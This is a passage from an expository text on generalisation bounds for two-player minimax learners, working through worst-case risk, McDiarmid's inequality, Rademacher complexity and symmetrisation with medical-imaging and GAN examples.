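# Generalisation bounds for two-player minimax learning

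## What does it mean for a minimax learner to generalise?

Statistical learning theory studies how well a model fitted to a finite sample performs on fresh data. In the standard setting, a single learner searches a class of models for one with a small average error on the sample. Minimax learning adds an adversary, who makes choices to increase the learner's error. Examples include adversarial training, where an attacker corrupts the inputs; generative adversarial networks (GANs), where one neural network produces fake images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones; and training a model for the worst-off of several groups of people. Both players work from the same limited data, and the learner's success there may not carry over to fresh data. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse the learner can do on fresh data than on the sample.

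### Two risks and two ways to fall short

The learner chooses a model w and the adversary chooses θ. The loss f(w,θ;z) on a data point z lies between 0 and 1, and a higher loss is worse for the learner. The learner has a sample S of n data points, z₁ to z_n, drawn independently from an unknown distribution.

Without an adversary, the population risk of a model is its expected loss on a fresh data point, and its empirical risk is its average loss on the sample. Empirical risk minimisation picks the model with the smallest empirical risk, because the population risk cannot be computed. The two risks can differ greatly. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), a tutorial, illustrates this with a scatter of points, a straight line that passes near them and a wiggly curve that passes through every one. The curve has zero error on the sample, but if the straight line is the true relationship, the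 curve will predict new points poorly.

With the adversary back in, each risk acquires a maximum:

r(w) = max over θ of E f(w,θ;z)

r_S(w) = max over θ of (1/n) Σ f(w,θ;z_i)

Here r(w) is the worst-case risk and r_S(w) is the empirical worst-case risk. If no θ attains the maximum, "max" means the least upper bound. Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues (2022), in *What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?*, use the same symbols and call r(w) the primal population risk. Minimax empirical risk minimisation picks the model w_S that minimises r_S(w).

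Two quantities measure how far the learned model w falls short. The generalisation gap, r(w) − r_S(w), is its worst-case risk on fresh data minus its worst-case risk on the sample. The excess worst-case risk, r(w) − r(w₀), is how much higher its worst-case risk on fresh data is than that of w₀, the best model in the class. For example, if w has a worst-case risk of 0.05 on the sample and 0.12 on fresh data, and w₀ has 0.09 on fresh data, the gap is 0.07 and the excess is 0.03.

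The gap matters because r(w) is by definition r_S(w) plus the gap. A good optimiser can reduce r_S(w), but the size of the gap is a statistical question. The excess compares the learner with the best in its class, so it doesn't measure whether the class is any good. In a one-player problem, a small gap leads to a small excess for the empirical minimiser, but Ozdaglar and colleagues show that this can fail when there is an adversary.

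One could also judge the two players together. *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (Zeng, Lei and Ying, 2026) does this with the weak primal-dual risk, which adds up what each player could gain by switching while the other stays put. This measure suits games with a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone. Ozdaglar and colleagues point out that games with neural networks usually lack one. A simpler reason to concentrate on r(w) is that the learner keeps only w after training, and the next adversary can choose a new θ.

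### Three adversaries for one classifier

Suppose a classifier reads chest X-rays and reports whether the patient has pneumonia. Its loss on a scan is 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. How much an adversary can increase this loss depends mostly on when the adversary has to commit to a strategy.

Suppose ten hospitals will use the classifier and its designers care about its error rate at the hospital where it performs worst. The adversary picks a hospital θ from 1 to 10. Let each data point z be a bundle of ten labelled scans, one from each hospital, and let f(w,θ;z) be the loss on the scan from hospital θ. A sample of n bundles then holds n scans per hospital, r_S(w) is the highest of the ten error rates on the sample, and r(w) is the highest of the ten true error rates. The adversary is shared, meaning that it makes one choice for all the data, so the maximum is outside the average.

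This problem is usually called group distributionally robust optimisation. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) states the sample version the same way, as minimising the largest group average. *A variance reduced framework for (non)smooth nonconvex-nonconcave stochastic minimax problems* (2026) lists uses in healthcare, recommendation and language processing, and lets the adversary spread weights over the groups instead of choosing one. The worst-case loss is the same because, as *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) explains, the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so the adversary can do no better than to put all the weight on the group with the highest loss.

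In a GAN, the critic is a shared adversary with far more options to choose from. Here w is the generator, which turns random noise into images, θ contains all the critic's network weights, and z pairs one real image with one draw of noise. The critic does well when it scores real images near 1 and generated ones near 0, and the same critic has to score every image. (The usual GAN loss needs rescaling, and sometimes clipping, to fit between 0 and 1.) Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Train simultaneously, generalize better*, interpret r(w) for GANs as a divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of generated images is from the real one.

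Now let an attacker tamper with the X-rays, changing each pixel by at most some small amount γ. This attacker looks at every scan and tailors the change to it. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, write U(x) for the set of altered versions of an input x and define the robust risk as

E [ max over x′ in U(x) of the loss on x′ ]

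The maximum has moved inside the expectation. This is a per-example adversary.

A more extreme opponent ignores the data and searches every image that could ever reach the classifier for one that it misclassifies. The loss is then a maximum over inputs, with no expectation, and is called the worst-input loss. A classifier that fails on one scan in a billion has an average loss of 0.000000001 and a worst-input loss of 1, but a random sample of a million scans has only about a one in a thousand chance of containing a failure.

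An attacker that adds one shared perturbation to every input can do less damage than one that computes a new perturbation for each input, even when both choose from the same set. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) compares the two on images, where a shared perturbation acts much like a semi-transparent sticker on a camera. The risk under the shared attacker is never higher than under the per-example attacker, which could always apply the shared perturbation to every image. If the attacker must use one perturbation for each group of images, doubling the group size from one to two, to four and so on can only lower the risk or leave it unchanged. The shared attacker is still worth defending against, because its perturbation works on images that nobody has seen yet, while a per-example attack needs each input in advance.

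### When the maximum and the expectation can trade places

For any θ and any z, the loss f(w,θ;z) is at most the largest loss that some choice could cause at that z. Average over z, then take the best θ on the left, and the result is

max over θ of E f(w,θ;z) ≤ E [ max over θ of f(w,θ;z) ]

How much of ordinary learning theory survives the arrival of an adversary depends largely on whether the two sides are equal.

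For a per-example adversary they are. Treat the attacker's choice θ as a complete rule that assigns to every possible scan x an altered scan in U(x). The loss at one scan depends on what the rule does there and on nothing it does elsewhere, so picking the most damaging change for one patient costs the attacker nothing with the next. The best rule is simply the collection of best separate moves. Ozdaglar and colleagues make the argument by treating θ as an infinitely long list with one entry per data point. Define the harder loss

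f_max(w;z) = max over θ of f(w,θ;z)

and it follows that r(w) = E f_max(w;z). The argument works for any distribution, including the one that puts weight 1/n on each sample point, so r_S(w) is the plain average of f_max(w;z_i) over the sample. The game has become a one-player problem with a less forgiving loss, and theorems about empirical risk minimisation apply to it directly. Whether they give useful numbers depends on how complicated f_max is.

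The attacker's rule must be measurable, meaning regular enough for its expected loss to be defined. Picking a best move separately at each of uncountably many points does not guarantee this, though the problem does not arise on a finite sample. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) uses a measurable selection theorem to obtain measurable rules that come arbitrarily close to the maximum. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) uses a related theorem to show that a best attack map exists in its own setting, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) sets out when several definitions of adversarial risk agree. Montasser and colleagues assume measurability in a footnote, which is reasonable for most purposes.

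*Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) describes the same attack differently. It keeps the original loss and lets the attacker's rule move the data, so that the robust risk equals the ordinary risk under a shifted distribution. The difficulty is that the shifted distribution depends on the model, while standard theory assumes that the distribution stays fixed as the learner compares models. Including the attack in the loss instead avoids this difficulty.

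When the adversary is shared, the two sides usually differ. Suppose there are two hospitals, and the classifier errs independently on 20% of scans at one and 30% at the other. An adversary who must choose a hospital in advance gets 0.30. An adversary who can see each bundle first and pick a misclassified scan, if there is one, gets 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. In a GAN, swapping the maximum and the expectation would make the objective useless for comparing generators. A critic chosen separately for each pair of images could always score the real one 1 and the fake one 0, so every generator would get the same worst score.

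The same inequality, applied to the random draw of S, shows that for a fixed model the average of r_S(w) over many samples is at least r(w). Suppose the classifier has a true error rate of 20% at all ten hospitals, and the sample holds 50 scans from each. The sample error rates will vary by chance, and the highest of the ten will be around 29% on average. The adversary overfits by choosing the hospital with that rate. This cannot happen to a fixed model against a per-example adversary, because r_S(w) is then an average of independent terms with mean r(w). Against a shared adversary, r_S(w) is a maximum of averages. This is one reason why proofs in this area rely on McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to far more than plain averages.

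### Why a bound for one fixed model is not enough

If we fix a model and a choice for the adversary before drawing the data, the sample average of the loss has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), or 0.01 for 2,500 data points. This bound doesn't directly apply to the model the learner chooses, because that choice depends on the same data.

Suppose 1,000 models each guess pneumonia or no pneumonia by their own coin flips, so that each has a true error rate of one half, and all are tested on ten scans. A given model gets all ten right with probability 1/1024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does is about 62%. If one does, empirical risk minimisation will pick it because its error on those scans is zero. The 1/1024 probability is correct for a single model fixed in advance, but it does not apply to a model chosen for its results on the scans.

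van der Laan (2026), in *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization*, separates two sources of randomness here, the sample average and the function being averaged. The starting point of that guide, called the basic inequality, carries over to the minimax case almost unchanged. Since w_S minimises r_S, the value r_S(w_S) is at most r_S(w₀), and therefore

r(w_S) − r(w₀) ≤ [ r(w_S) − r_S(w_S) ] + [ r_S(w₀) − r(w₀) ]

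The last bracket concerns w₀, which does not depend on the sample. The bracket before it is the generalisation gap at the fitted model, and it is the difficult term. A shared adversary makes it more difficult, because the θ that attains r_S(w) also depends on the sample.

The standard remedy is uniform convergence, which requires sample averages to lie close to expectations for all candidates in a class at once. This is more than seems necessary, since it includes models the learner would never choose. If r_S(w) is within ε of r(w) for every model w, then it is within ε for whichever one the learner picks, so each bracket above is at most ε and the excess worst-case risk is at most 2ε. With 1,000 scans instead of ten, the probability that any of the 1,000 coin-flipping models has a sample error rate more than 0.1 from its true error rate is below one in 100,000.

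### Measuring the size of a class

With finitely many models one can count them. Real classes are infinite, and theorists need another notion of size.

For yes/no classifiers, the classical notion is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that flag a patient whose temperature exceeds some threshold have VC dimension 1. They can flag or pass any single reading, depending on the threshold, but no threshold flags the lower of two different readings and passes the higher. Rules that flag readings inside an interval have VC dimension 2. They can label two points in any way, but they cannot flag the outer two of three points and pass the middle one. Montasser and colleagues recall that in ordinary classification, a class is learnable from a finite sample, whatever the distribution, exactly when its VC dimension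 is finite.

The VC dimension takes no account of the data at hand and it suits yes/no outcomes. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) gives these as the reasons to prefer Rademacher complexity, which works for real-valued losses and adapts to the sample. Attach to each sample point a sign σ_i, plus or minus 1, by a fair coin flip. The Rademacher complexity of a class of functions h is

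E [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(z_i) ]

or in words, how well the best function in the class can match pure noise. A class with one function scores exactly 0, since it cannot adapt to the signs. A class with two constant functions, 0 and 1, scores about 0.04 at n = 100, because it can at least follow the majority sign. A class that contains every function with values between 0 and 1 scores one half (if no data point repeats), since it can output 1 wherever the sign is plus and 0 wherever it is minus.

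In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), the resulting bound is that the true risk is at most the empirical risk plus twice the Rademacher complexity, plus a term that depends on n and the desired confidence. The class of all functions has Rademacher complexity one half, so the complexity term alone is 1, and the bound adds nothing to the fact that a loss between 0 and 1 is at most 1. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, warn that for large neural networks, too, these bounds are often so large that they are vacuous.

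We need to measure the class of losses. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) makes this point for learning in general, and it matters more when there is an adversary. With a shared adversary, the class contains the function z ↦ f(w,θ;z) for every pair of w and θ, so it depends on the choices available to both players. With a per-example adversary, it contains one function z ↦ f_max(w;z) for each model w, which already accounts for the attack.

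A last distinction is between proper learners, which must return a member of the class they compete with, and improper learners, which may return anything that does nearly as well as the best member. Suppose a learner fits three of the interval rules from the earlier example, flagging readings from 0 to 6, from 0 to 1 and from 5 to 6, and then takes a majority vote. The vote flags 0 to 1 and 5 to 6 and passes everything between. No single interval does that, so the learner is improper. Empirical risk minimisation is always proper, and in ordinary yes/no classification it can learn any class that is learnable at all. Montasser and colleagues prove that this is no longer true with a per-example adversary, because some classes of VC dimension 1 can be learned robustly but not by any proper learner.

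## Why use McDiarmid's inequality when Hoeffding's is simpler?

Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages, but the empirical worst-case risk r_S(w) is a maximum of averages. Hoeffding's inequality is still enough if both players have finitely many options. Most models and adversaries have infinitely many, and the usual tool for those is McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to maxima as well as averages. However, it is easy to misread what it implies about a maximum.

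### From one pair to a trillion

We write r(w,θ) for the expected loss E f(w,θ;z) of a fixed pair (w,θ), and r_S(w,θ) for its average loss on the sample. The worst-case risks r(w) and r_S(w) are the maxima of these over θ.

Wassily Hoeffding proved the inequality in 1963, in *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables*. For losses between 0 and 1, the two-sided form in MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* becomes

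P( |r_S(w,θ) − r(w,θ)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

This holds for any pair (w,θ) that does not depend on the sample. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05, for 95% confidence, gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is about 0.014 for 10,000 data points. So if a classifier misclassifies 12% of 10,000 X-rays from one hospital, its true error rate there is between 10.6% and 13.4%, with 95% confidence.

Suppose the learner has a million models and the adversary has a million choices, which makes 10¹² pairs. By the union bound, the probability that at least one pair fails is at most the sum of the pairs' failure probabilities. If each pair fails with probability at most 0.05/10¹², then with 95% confidence no pair fails. The ln 40 in the formula becomes ln(4×10¹³), and t rises to about 0.040. This is only about three times the margin for one pair, because the number of pairs is inside a logarithm, which is under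 a square root. A million models with no adversary would need a margin of 0.030.

The same margin applies to the worst-case risk, because if two lists of numbers differ by at most 0.040 in every position, their maxima also differ by at most 0.040. So r_S(w) is within 0.040 of r(w) for all million models, including the one the learner picks, and the excess worst-case risk is at most 0.080.

### Where counting runs out

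A small neural network might have a million parameters of 32 bits each, so there are 2 to the power 32,000,000 possible networks. With 10,000 data points, the union bound gives a margin of 33, even though the loss can't exceed 1. A margin of 0.040 would take about seven billion data points. If the parameters are real numbers, there are infinitely many possible networks and the bound is infinite. An adversary with a continuous range of choices causes the same problem even if the learner has only one model.

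The union bound is loose because it adds the failure probabilities of all pairs, even when the failures mostly overlap. For example, a rule that flags patients with a temperature above 38.00 degrees and one that flags those above 38.01 degrees disagree only about the few patients in between, so a sample that is misleading about one rule is almost certainly misleading about the other.

A way out is to treat the largest deviation as a single random number:

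Φ(S) = max over w and θ of [ r(w,θ) − r_S(w,θ) ]

If Φ(S) is at most ε, then r(w) ≤ r_S(w) + ε for every model w. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to Φ(S), because Φ(S) is a maximum over models rather than a sum of independent terms. The proof of Hoeffding's inequality splits the exponential of such a sum into a product with one factor for each data point, and the exponential of a maximum does not split this way.

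### McDiarmid's inequality

Let g(z₁, …, z_n) be a function of n independent data points. Suppose that replacing the i-th point and leaving the rest alone changes g by at most c_i. This is the bounded differences property, and McDiarmid's inequality says that any such function satisfies

P( g − E g ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −2t² / (c₁² + … + c_n²) )

The same bound holds for the probability that g falls short of its mean by t or more. The function g does not have to be a sum. Zhao states the general principle in *Concentration of measure*: "A Lipschitz function of many independent random variables is concentrated". Here, Lipschitz means that no single variable has much influence on the function's value.

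A small game shows the idea of the proof. The adversary sees three tosses of a fair coin, then bets on heads or tails for all three. Its score g is the fraction of tosses that match the bet. The adversary bets on whichever side came up more often, so it scores 1 with probability 1/4, when all three tosses agree, and 2/3 otherwise. Its average score is 3/4.

Suppose we reveal the tosses one at a time and update the expected score after each. This expectation is 3/4 at the start and after the first toss. The second toss raises it to 5/6 if the first two tosses match and lowers it to 2/3 if they don't. The third toss moves it to either 1 or 2/3 if it was 5/6, and leaves it unchanged if it was 2/3. The sequence starts at the mean of g and ends at g, so its steps add up to g − E g. Each step is zero on average given the earlier tosses, which makes the sequence a martingale.

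Zhao presents the general proof by defining Z_i as the expected value of g given the first i data points, then following four steps.

1. Given the first i − 1 points, every possible value of Z_i lies in an interval of length c_i. For any fixed values of the later points, changing z_i moves g by at most c_i. The points are independent, so the later ones have the same distribution whatever z_i turns out to be, and averaging over them keeps the limit. In the coin game c_i is 1/3, and the last toss can use all of it, since it takes the expected score from 5/6 to either 2/3 or 1.

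2. Hoeffding's lemma says that if X has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c, then E e^{sX} ≤ e^{s²c²/8} for any number s. Apply this to the step Z_i − Z_{i−1}, given the first i − 1 points.

3. Remove the last step with the lemma, then the one before it, and so on back to the first. The result is E e^{s(g − E g)} ≤ exp( s²(c₁² + … + c_n²)/8 ).

4. By Markov's inequality, the probability that g − E g reaches t is at most e^{−st} times that bound. The best choice of s is 4t / (c₁² + … + c_n²), which gives McDiarmid's inequality.

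The exponential splits into factors after all, although the steps of a martingale, unlike the terms of Hoeffding's sum, may depend on each other.

The interval in step 1 gives a better constant. If we used only the fact that each step is at most c_i in size, we would get Azuma's inequality, whose exponent is four times smaller. Zhao calls this loss usually unimportant, but it doubles the margin, from 0.014 to 0.027 in the running example. *Lecture Notes* (2019), on robust statistical learning theory, gets the better constant without martingales. It bounds the entropy of e^{sg} (a measure of how unevenly that variable is spread) one data point at a time, applying Hoeffding's lemma to each.

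### Replacing one data point

To use the inequality we have to find the c_i. Fix a model w and replace one point z_i in S by z_i′, which gives a new sample S′. For each θ, the average r_S(w,θ) changes by the difference between two losses divided by n, which is at most 1/n. Let θ̂ be the adversary's best choice on S. Then

r_S(w) = r_S(w,θ̂) ≤ r_{S′}(w,θ̂) + 1/n ≤ r_{S′}(w) + 1/n

The first inequality compares the same θ̂ on both samples, and the second holds because the adversary on S′ does at least as well as θ̂. Exchanging S and S′ shows that r_S(w) changes by at most 1/n in either direction.

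The adversary's choice may change completely. Suppose hospitals 3 and 7 tie for the most errors, with 15 in 50 scans each. Replacing one bundle could leave hospital 3 with 14 errors and hospital 7 with 16. The adversary must then choose hospital 7, but the maximum error rate has only risen from 15/50 to 16/50.

The same argument works for Φ(S), with pairs (w,θ) in place of θ, because r(w,θ) does not depend on the sample. *Compote* (2026), on recommender systems, writes out this check for a loss bounded by log(1/ε) instead of 1. Replacing one example then changes the largest deviation by at most log(1/ε)/n. For ε = 0.001, the margin is 6.9 times as wide, and shrinking it back takes about 48 times as much data.

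McDiarmid's inequality therefore gives Φ(S) the same margin around its mean as Hoeffding's inequality gives a single average, regardless of the number of options. *Seasoning Generative Models for a Generalization Aftertaste* (2026) uses this to bound the gap between the true distribution and the sample, as measured by the best critic in a class of GAN-like critics. The bound is a Rademacher complexity plus a term proportional to √(ln(1/δ)/2n), where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The class of critics affects the second term only through how large the critics' scores can get.

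The c_i need not be equal. Suppose one hospital supplies 9,900 scans and another supplies 100, and r_S(w) is the higher of the two error rates. Replacing one scan from the small hospital can move the maximum by 1/100. The 95% margin is about 0.14, ten times what 10,000 equally weighted scans would give, and nearly all of it is due to the 100 scans. This problem arises in federated learning, where a model learns from data held by many separate clients. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (2019) uses McDiarmid's inequality to prove a bound for a model that must do well on every mixture of the clients' data. The bound includes a skewness term that compares the mixture with the clients' shares of the sample.

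McDiarmid's inequality also works for quantities other than risks. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) applies it to the logarithm of an error bound computed from the data, after checking that replacing one data point changes the logarithm only slightly.

Some quantities, such as the worst-case risk r(w_S) of the model that the learner picks, can change too much with one data point for McDiarmid's inequality to be useful. Suppose two models tie on the sample with r_S(w) = 0.10, but their worst-case risks on fresh data are 0.11 and 0.30. Replacing one data point can change which model the learner picks and so move r(w_S) by 0.19. Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Guarantees via Algorithm-dependent Rademacher Complexity*, give this as the reason they cannot apply McDiarmid's inequality directly to the gap of a learned model. The usual solution is to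 apply it to Φ(S), which covers every model and so doesn't depend on which one the learner picks. Another is to use a stable algorithm. The largest loss at any sampled input can also change too much, since one new input can raise it from 0 to 1.

McDiarmid's inequality may also fail to apply when the loss is unbounded. For example, some image generators learn by removing random Gaussian noise from training images. The noise has no upper limit, so there may be no finite bound c_i on how much the function can change when one input changes. *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (Birrell, 2026) extends the inequality to such cases by letting the bounds depend on the data and the noise. Birrell notes that the classical inequality still has better constants when the changes have a uniform bound.

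### The mean of a maximum is too high

McDiarmid's inequality applies to more functions than Hoeffding's, but it is not sharper. For a single average, every c_i is 1/n, so the squares add up to 1/n and the bound is exp(−2nt²), the same as Hoeffding's. *Bennett-type Generalization Bounds* (2013) classes the bounds that McDiarmid's inequality produces as "Hoeffding-type", because both inequalities come from Hoeffding's lemma.

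A more serious mistake is to think McDiarmid's inequality gives the value that the maximum concentrates around. With 10,000 data points and 95% confidence, r_S(w) is within 0.014 of its mean, E r_S(w), however many options the adversary has, but the inequality gives no information about where that mean is. Zhao's example is the chromatic number of a random graph, the smallest number of colours that can label its points so that no two connected points match. Mathematicians used bounded differences to show that this number stays close to its mean before Bollobás worked out, in 1988, roughly how large it is.

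For a maximum, the mean is never below the population value, as in the earlier example of ten hospitals with equal error rates. Let θ* be the adversary's best choice against w on fresh data, so that r(w,θ*) = r(w). On every sample, r_S(w) is at least r_S(w,θ*), which is an ordinary average with mean r(w), and so

E r_S(w) ≥ r(w)

*Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) proves the same result for agents that use the highest average reward so far as their estimate of the best action's value. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) adds that equality holds exactly when, with probability one, the truly best choices rank highest in the sample.

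Suppose the adversary has 100 choices with independent losses, each with a true loss of 0.5, and the sample has 1,000 points. Each sample average has a standard deviation of 0.016, and the highest of 100 such averages is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. So r_S(w) averages about 0.54, although r(w) is exactly 0.5. With 100,000 points, r_S(w) would average 0.504.

With a million such choices and 1,000 points, r_S(w) averages about 0.58. On almost every sample, r(w) differs from r_S(w) by more than McDiarmid's margin of 0.043.

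*Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) notes that the bias is particularly large when the true means are nearly equal. If one of the 100 choices had a true loss of 0.6 and the rest stayed at 0.5, that choice would almost always have the highest average loss on 1,000 points, and the bias would be below 0.0001. A general upper bound, which van Hasselt takes from earlier work, uses only the variances of the averages. It is loose here, allowing a bias of 0.16 in the original example, where the actual bias is 0.04.

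There is also no general way to remove the bias. Van Hasselt cites proofs that no estimator of the largest mean is unbiased for all sets of normal distributions. One could let the adversary choose θ on half of the data and measure the loss on the other half, but the estimate is then too low on average whenever the adversary might pick a θ that isn't truly the worst, and a safety guarantee should not underestimate the worst-case loss.

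For a fixed model w, the upward bias of r_S(w) does not invalidate an upper bound on r(w). Since r(w) ≤ E r_S(w), the one-sided form of McDiarmid's inequality gives r(w) ≤ r_S(w) + 0.012 with 95% confidence at n = 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to the single pair (w,θ*), gives the same result. The size of the adversary's set does not affect this bound, and the difficulty arises because the learner uses the sample to choose w.

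The learner's choice creates a bias in the opposite direction. Van Hasselt describes an experiment in which Varma and Simon tuned a classifier on artificial data. Its true error rate was 50%, but the best setting appeared to have an error rate of 41.7%. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves a version of this for AI leaderboards, where the best of several noisy scores for equally good models is, on average, higher than their expected performance. In minimax empirical risk minimisation, the adversary inflates r_S(w) for each model and the learner then picks the model with the lowest value, so r_S(w_S) can be too high or too low.

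Using Φ(S) avoids having to work out which effect wins. Its mean is at least zero, since each deviation r(w,θ) − r_S(w,θ) has mean zero and the maximum is at least as large as any of them. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

McDiarmid's inequality gives the square-root term in the bound. The size of both players' classes affects the bound through E Φ(S), which a separate argument called symmetrisation bounds by a Rademacher complexity.

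### Losses that vary little

Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities use only the range of the loss. A classifier that errs on 1% of scans has a 0-or-1 loss with variance 0.0099, far below the largest possible value of 1/4, but both inequalities give it the same margin as a coin flip. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance σ² into account:

P( r_S(w,θ) − r(w,θ) ≥ t ) ≤ exp( −nt² / (2σ² + 2t/3) )

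For this classifier and 10,000 scans, the two-sided 95% margin falls from 0.014 to 0.0028. Getting the smaller margin from Hoeffding's inequality would take about 230,000 scans.

Talagrand's inequality does the same for maxima. *Lecture Notes* gives Bousquet's version of it, which for Φ(S) implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + √( 2v ln(1/δ) / n ) + ln(1/δ) / 3n

Here v is the largest variance of the loss over all pairs, plus 2 E Φ(S). If that variance is 0.0099 and E Φ(S) is 0.002, then at n = 10,000 and 95% confidence this bound adds 0.0030 to E Φ(S), while McDiarmid's inequality adds 0.012.

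Bousquet's inequality improves on McDiarmid's only if the variance is small for every pair in the class. A single pair with a 0-or-1 loss and an error rate of one half has variance 1/4, which makes the square-root term at least as large as McDiarmid's. Most classes contain a model that bad. Good models have smaller variance, because the variance of a loss between 0 and 1 is at most its mean. If the worst-case risk r(w) is 0.01, the variance is at most 0.01 whatever the adversary chooses. A proof can therefore first rule out the models with a high worst-case risk and then apply Bousquet's inequality to the rest. This takes more work than McDiarmid's inequality, which needs only the range of the loss.

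## How is a worst-case guarantee derived, step by step?

Under the standard guarantee for a shared adversary, the empirical worst-case risk r_S(w) is close to the worst-case risk r(w) for every model w at once. The proof is the textbook one for a single learner, applied to the losses of all pairs (w,θ). The Rademacher complexity of this joint class is

R_n = E [ max over w and θ of (1/n) Σ σ_i f(w,θ;z_i) ]

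where the σ_i are random signs. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every model w satisfies

|r(w) − r_S(w)| ≤ 2R_n + √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

### The proof

1. Replace the difference of two maxima with a maximum of differences. Let θ_w be the adversary's best choice against w on fresh data. The adversary's best choice on the sample does at least as well there as θ_w, so r_S(w) ≥ r_S(w,θ_w), and therefore

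   r(w) − r_S(w) ≤ r(w,θ_w) − r_S(w,θ_w) ≤ Φ(S)

   where Φ(S) is again the largest value of r(w,θ) − r_S(w,θ) over all pairs. Starting from the adversary's best choice on the sample instead, the same argument bounds r_S(w) − r(w) by Φ′(S), the largest value of r_S(w,θ) − r(w,θ). This step can be wasteful. If two hospitals have true error rates of 0.30 and 0.10 and sample error rates of 0.30 and 0.20, the maxima agree exactly, but the largest difference is 0.10.

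2. Apply McDiarmid's inequality. As in the last section, Φ(S) exceeds its mean by more than √(ln(2/δ)/2n) with probability at most δ/2, and the same goes for Φ′(S). With probability at least 1 − δ neither happens, and only the two means remain.

3. Bound the means by symmetrisation. Imagine a second sample S′ of n fresh points, usually called a ghost sample because it exists only in the proof. For each pair, r(w,θ) is the average of r_{S′}(w,θ) over draws of S′. A maximum of averages is at most the average of the maximum, so

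   E Φ(S) ≤ E [ max over w and θ of (1/n) Σ ( f(w,θ;z_i′) − f(w,θ;z_i) ) ]

The points z_i and z_i′ come from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the expectation. A swap flips the sign of the i-th term for every pair (w,θ) at once. We can therefore multiply each term by an independent random sign σ_i, equally likely to be +1 or −1, without changing the expectation. Splitting the maximum into one for S′ and one for S then contributes R_n from each, so E Φ(S) ≤ 2R_n. The same argument works for Φ′(S).

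Bandeira and colleagues give this proof for a single learner, along with a thought experiment that explains the signs. If we split the sample at random into two halves and compare a model's loss on them, the difference is (2/n) Σ σ_i f(w,θ;z_i), where the sign σ_i records which half contains point i. So 2R_n is roughly the largest such difference over all pairs (w,θ). If it is small, the sample is probably a good guide to fresh data too.

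The coin game from the last section is small enough to check by hand. The adversary bets on heads or tails for three tosses, and the learner has no choice to make. The average of Φ(S) is exactly 1/4. The Rademacher complexity is also 1/4, so the theorem gives a bound of 1/2, twice the true value. The bound is loose because the final split allows a different best pair for each of S and S′.

A second source of pessimism, specific to games, is that the maximum in R_n is taken over both w and θ. The two players therefore cooperate to fit the noise, even though they are opponents in the game.

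R_n also depends on the unknown distribution, so nobody can compute it. Bandeira and colleagues replace it with the average over the signs alone, keeping the actual sample fixed. This average also changes by at most 1/n when one data point changes, so a second use of McDiarmid's inequality bounds how far it is likely to be from R_n. The replacement widens the margin. With 10,000 data points and 95% confidence, the last term of the one-sided bound rises from 0.012 to 0.041.

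### An example with infinitely many choices

Suppose a linear classifier gives each X-ray x a score w·x, where the image and the weights w are vectors of length at most 1. A positive score predicts pneumonia. The loss is 1 if the score has the wrong sign, 0 if it has the right sign and a magnitude of at least 0.5, and falls linearly in between. The adversary adds the same vector θ, of length at most 0.1, to every image. Both players now have a continuum of choices, and the images can have any number of pixels.

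Bandeira and colleagues prove that the scores of such classifiers, without the adversary, have a Rademacher complexity of at most 1/√n. The adversary's shift adds w·θ to every score. Because w·θ is the same for all images, its contribution is w·θ times the average of n random signs, which is typically about 1/√n in size. Since w·θ is at most 0.1, the shift adds at most 0.1/√n to the complexity. Multiplying scores by labels of plus or minus 1 doesn't change the complexity, because a random sign times a label is still a random sign. The loss changes at most twice as fast as the score, so by Talagrand's contraction lemma it at most doubles the complexity.

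Altogether, R_n is at most 2.2/√n. With 10,000 images, r_S(w) is within 0.058 of r(w) for every weight vector w, with 95% confidence. Without the adversary, the bound would be 0.054.

### From the gap to the excess risk

The theorem bounds the generalisation gap. For the excess worst-case risk of a learned model ŵ, we extend the basic inequality from the first section to three parts:

r(ŵ) − r(w₀) = [ r(ŵ) − r_S(ŵ) ] + [ r_S(ŵ) − r_S(w₀) ] + [ r_S(w₀) − r(w₀) ]

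The middle bracket is an optimisation error. It is at most zero if ŵ minimises r_S, and at most α if the training algorithm stops within α of the minimum. Zeng and colleagues also use optimisation theory for the optimisation error and the algorithm's stability for the generalisation error.

If each of the other two brackets is at most ε, the excess is at most 2ε + α. This argument bounds both brackets over the whole joint class, but part of the class is enough for each.

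By the first step of the proof, the gap at ŵ is at most r(ŵ,θ_ŵ) − r_S(ŵ,θ_ŵ). The learner chose ŵ using the sample, so the proof has to cover every model w. For each w, it needs to consider only one θ, the adversary's best response θ_w on fresh data, because θ_w does not depend on the sample.

In the last bracket the roles are reversed. The model w₀ does not depend on the sample, but the adversary's best choice against it on the sample does. So the proof needs every θ, but only against w₀:

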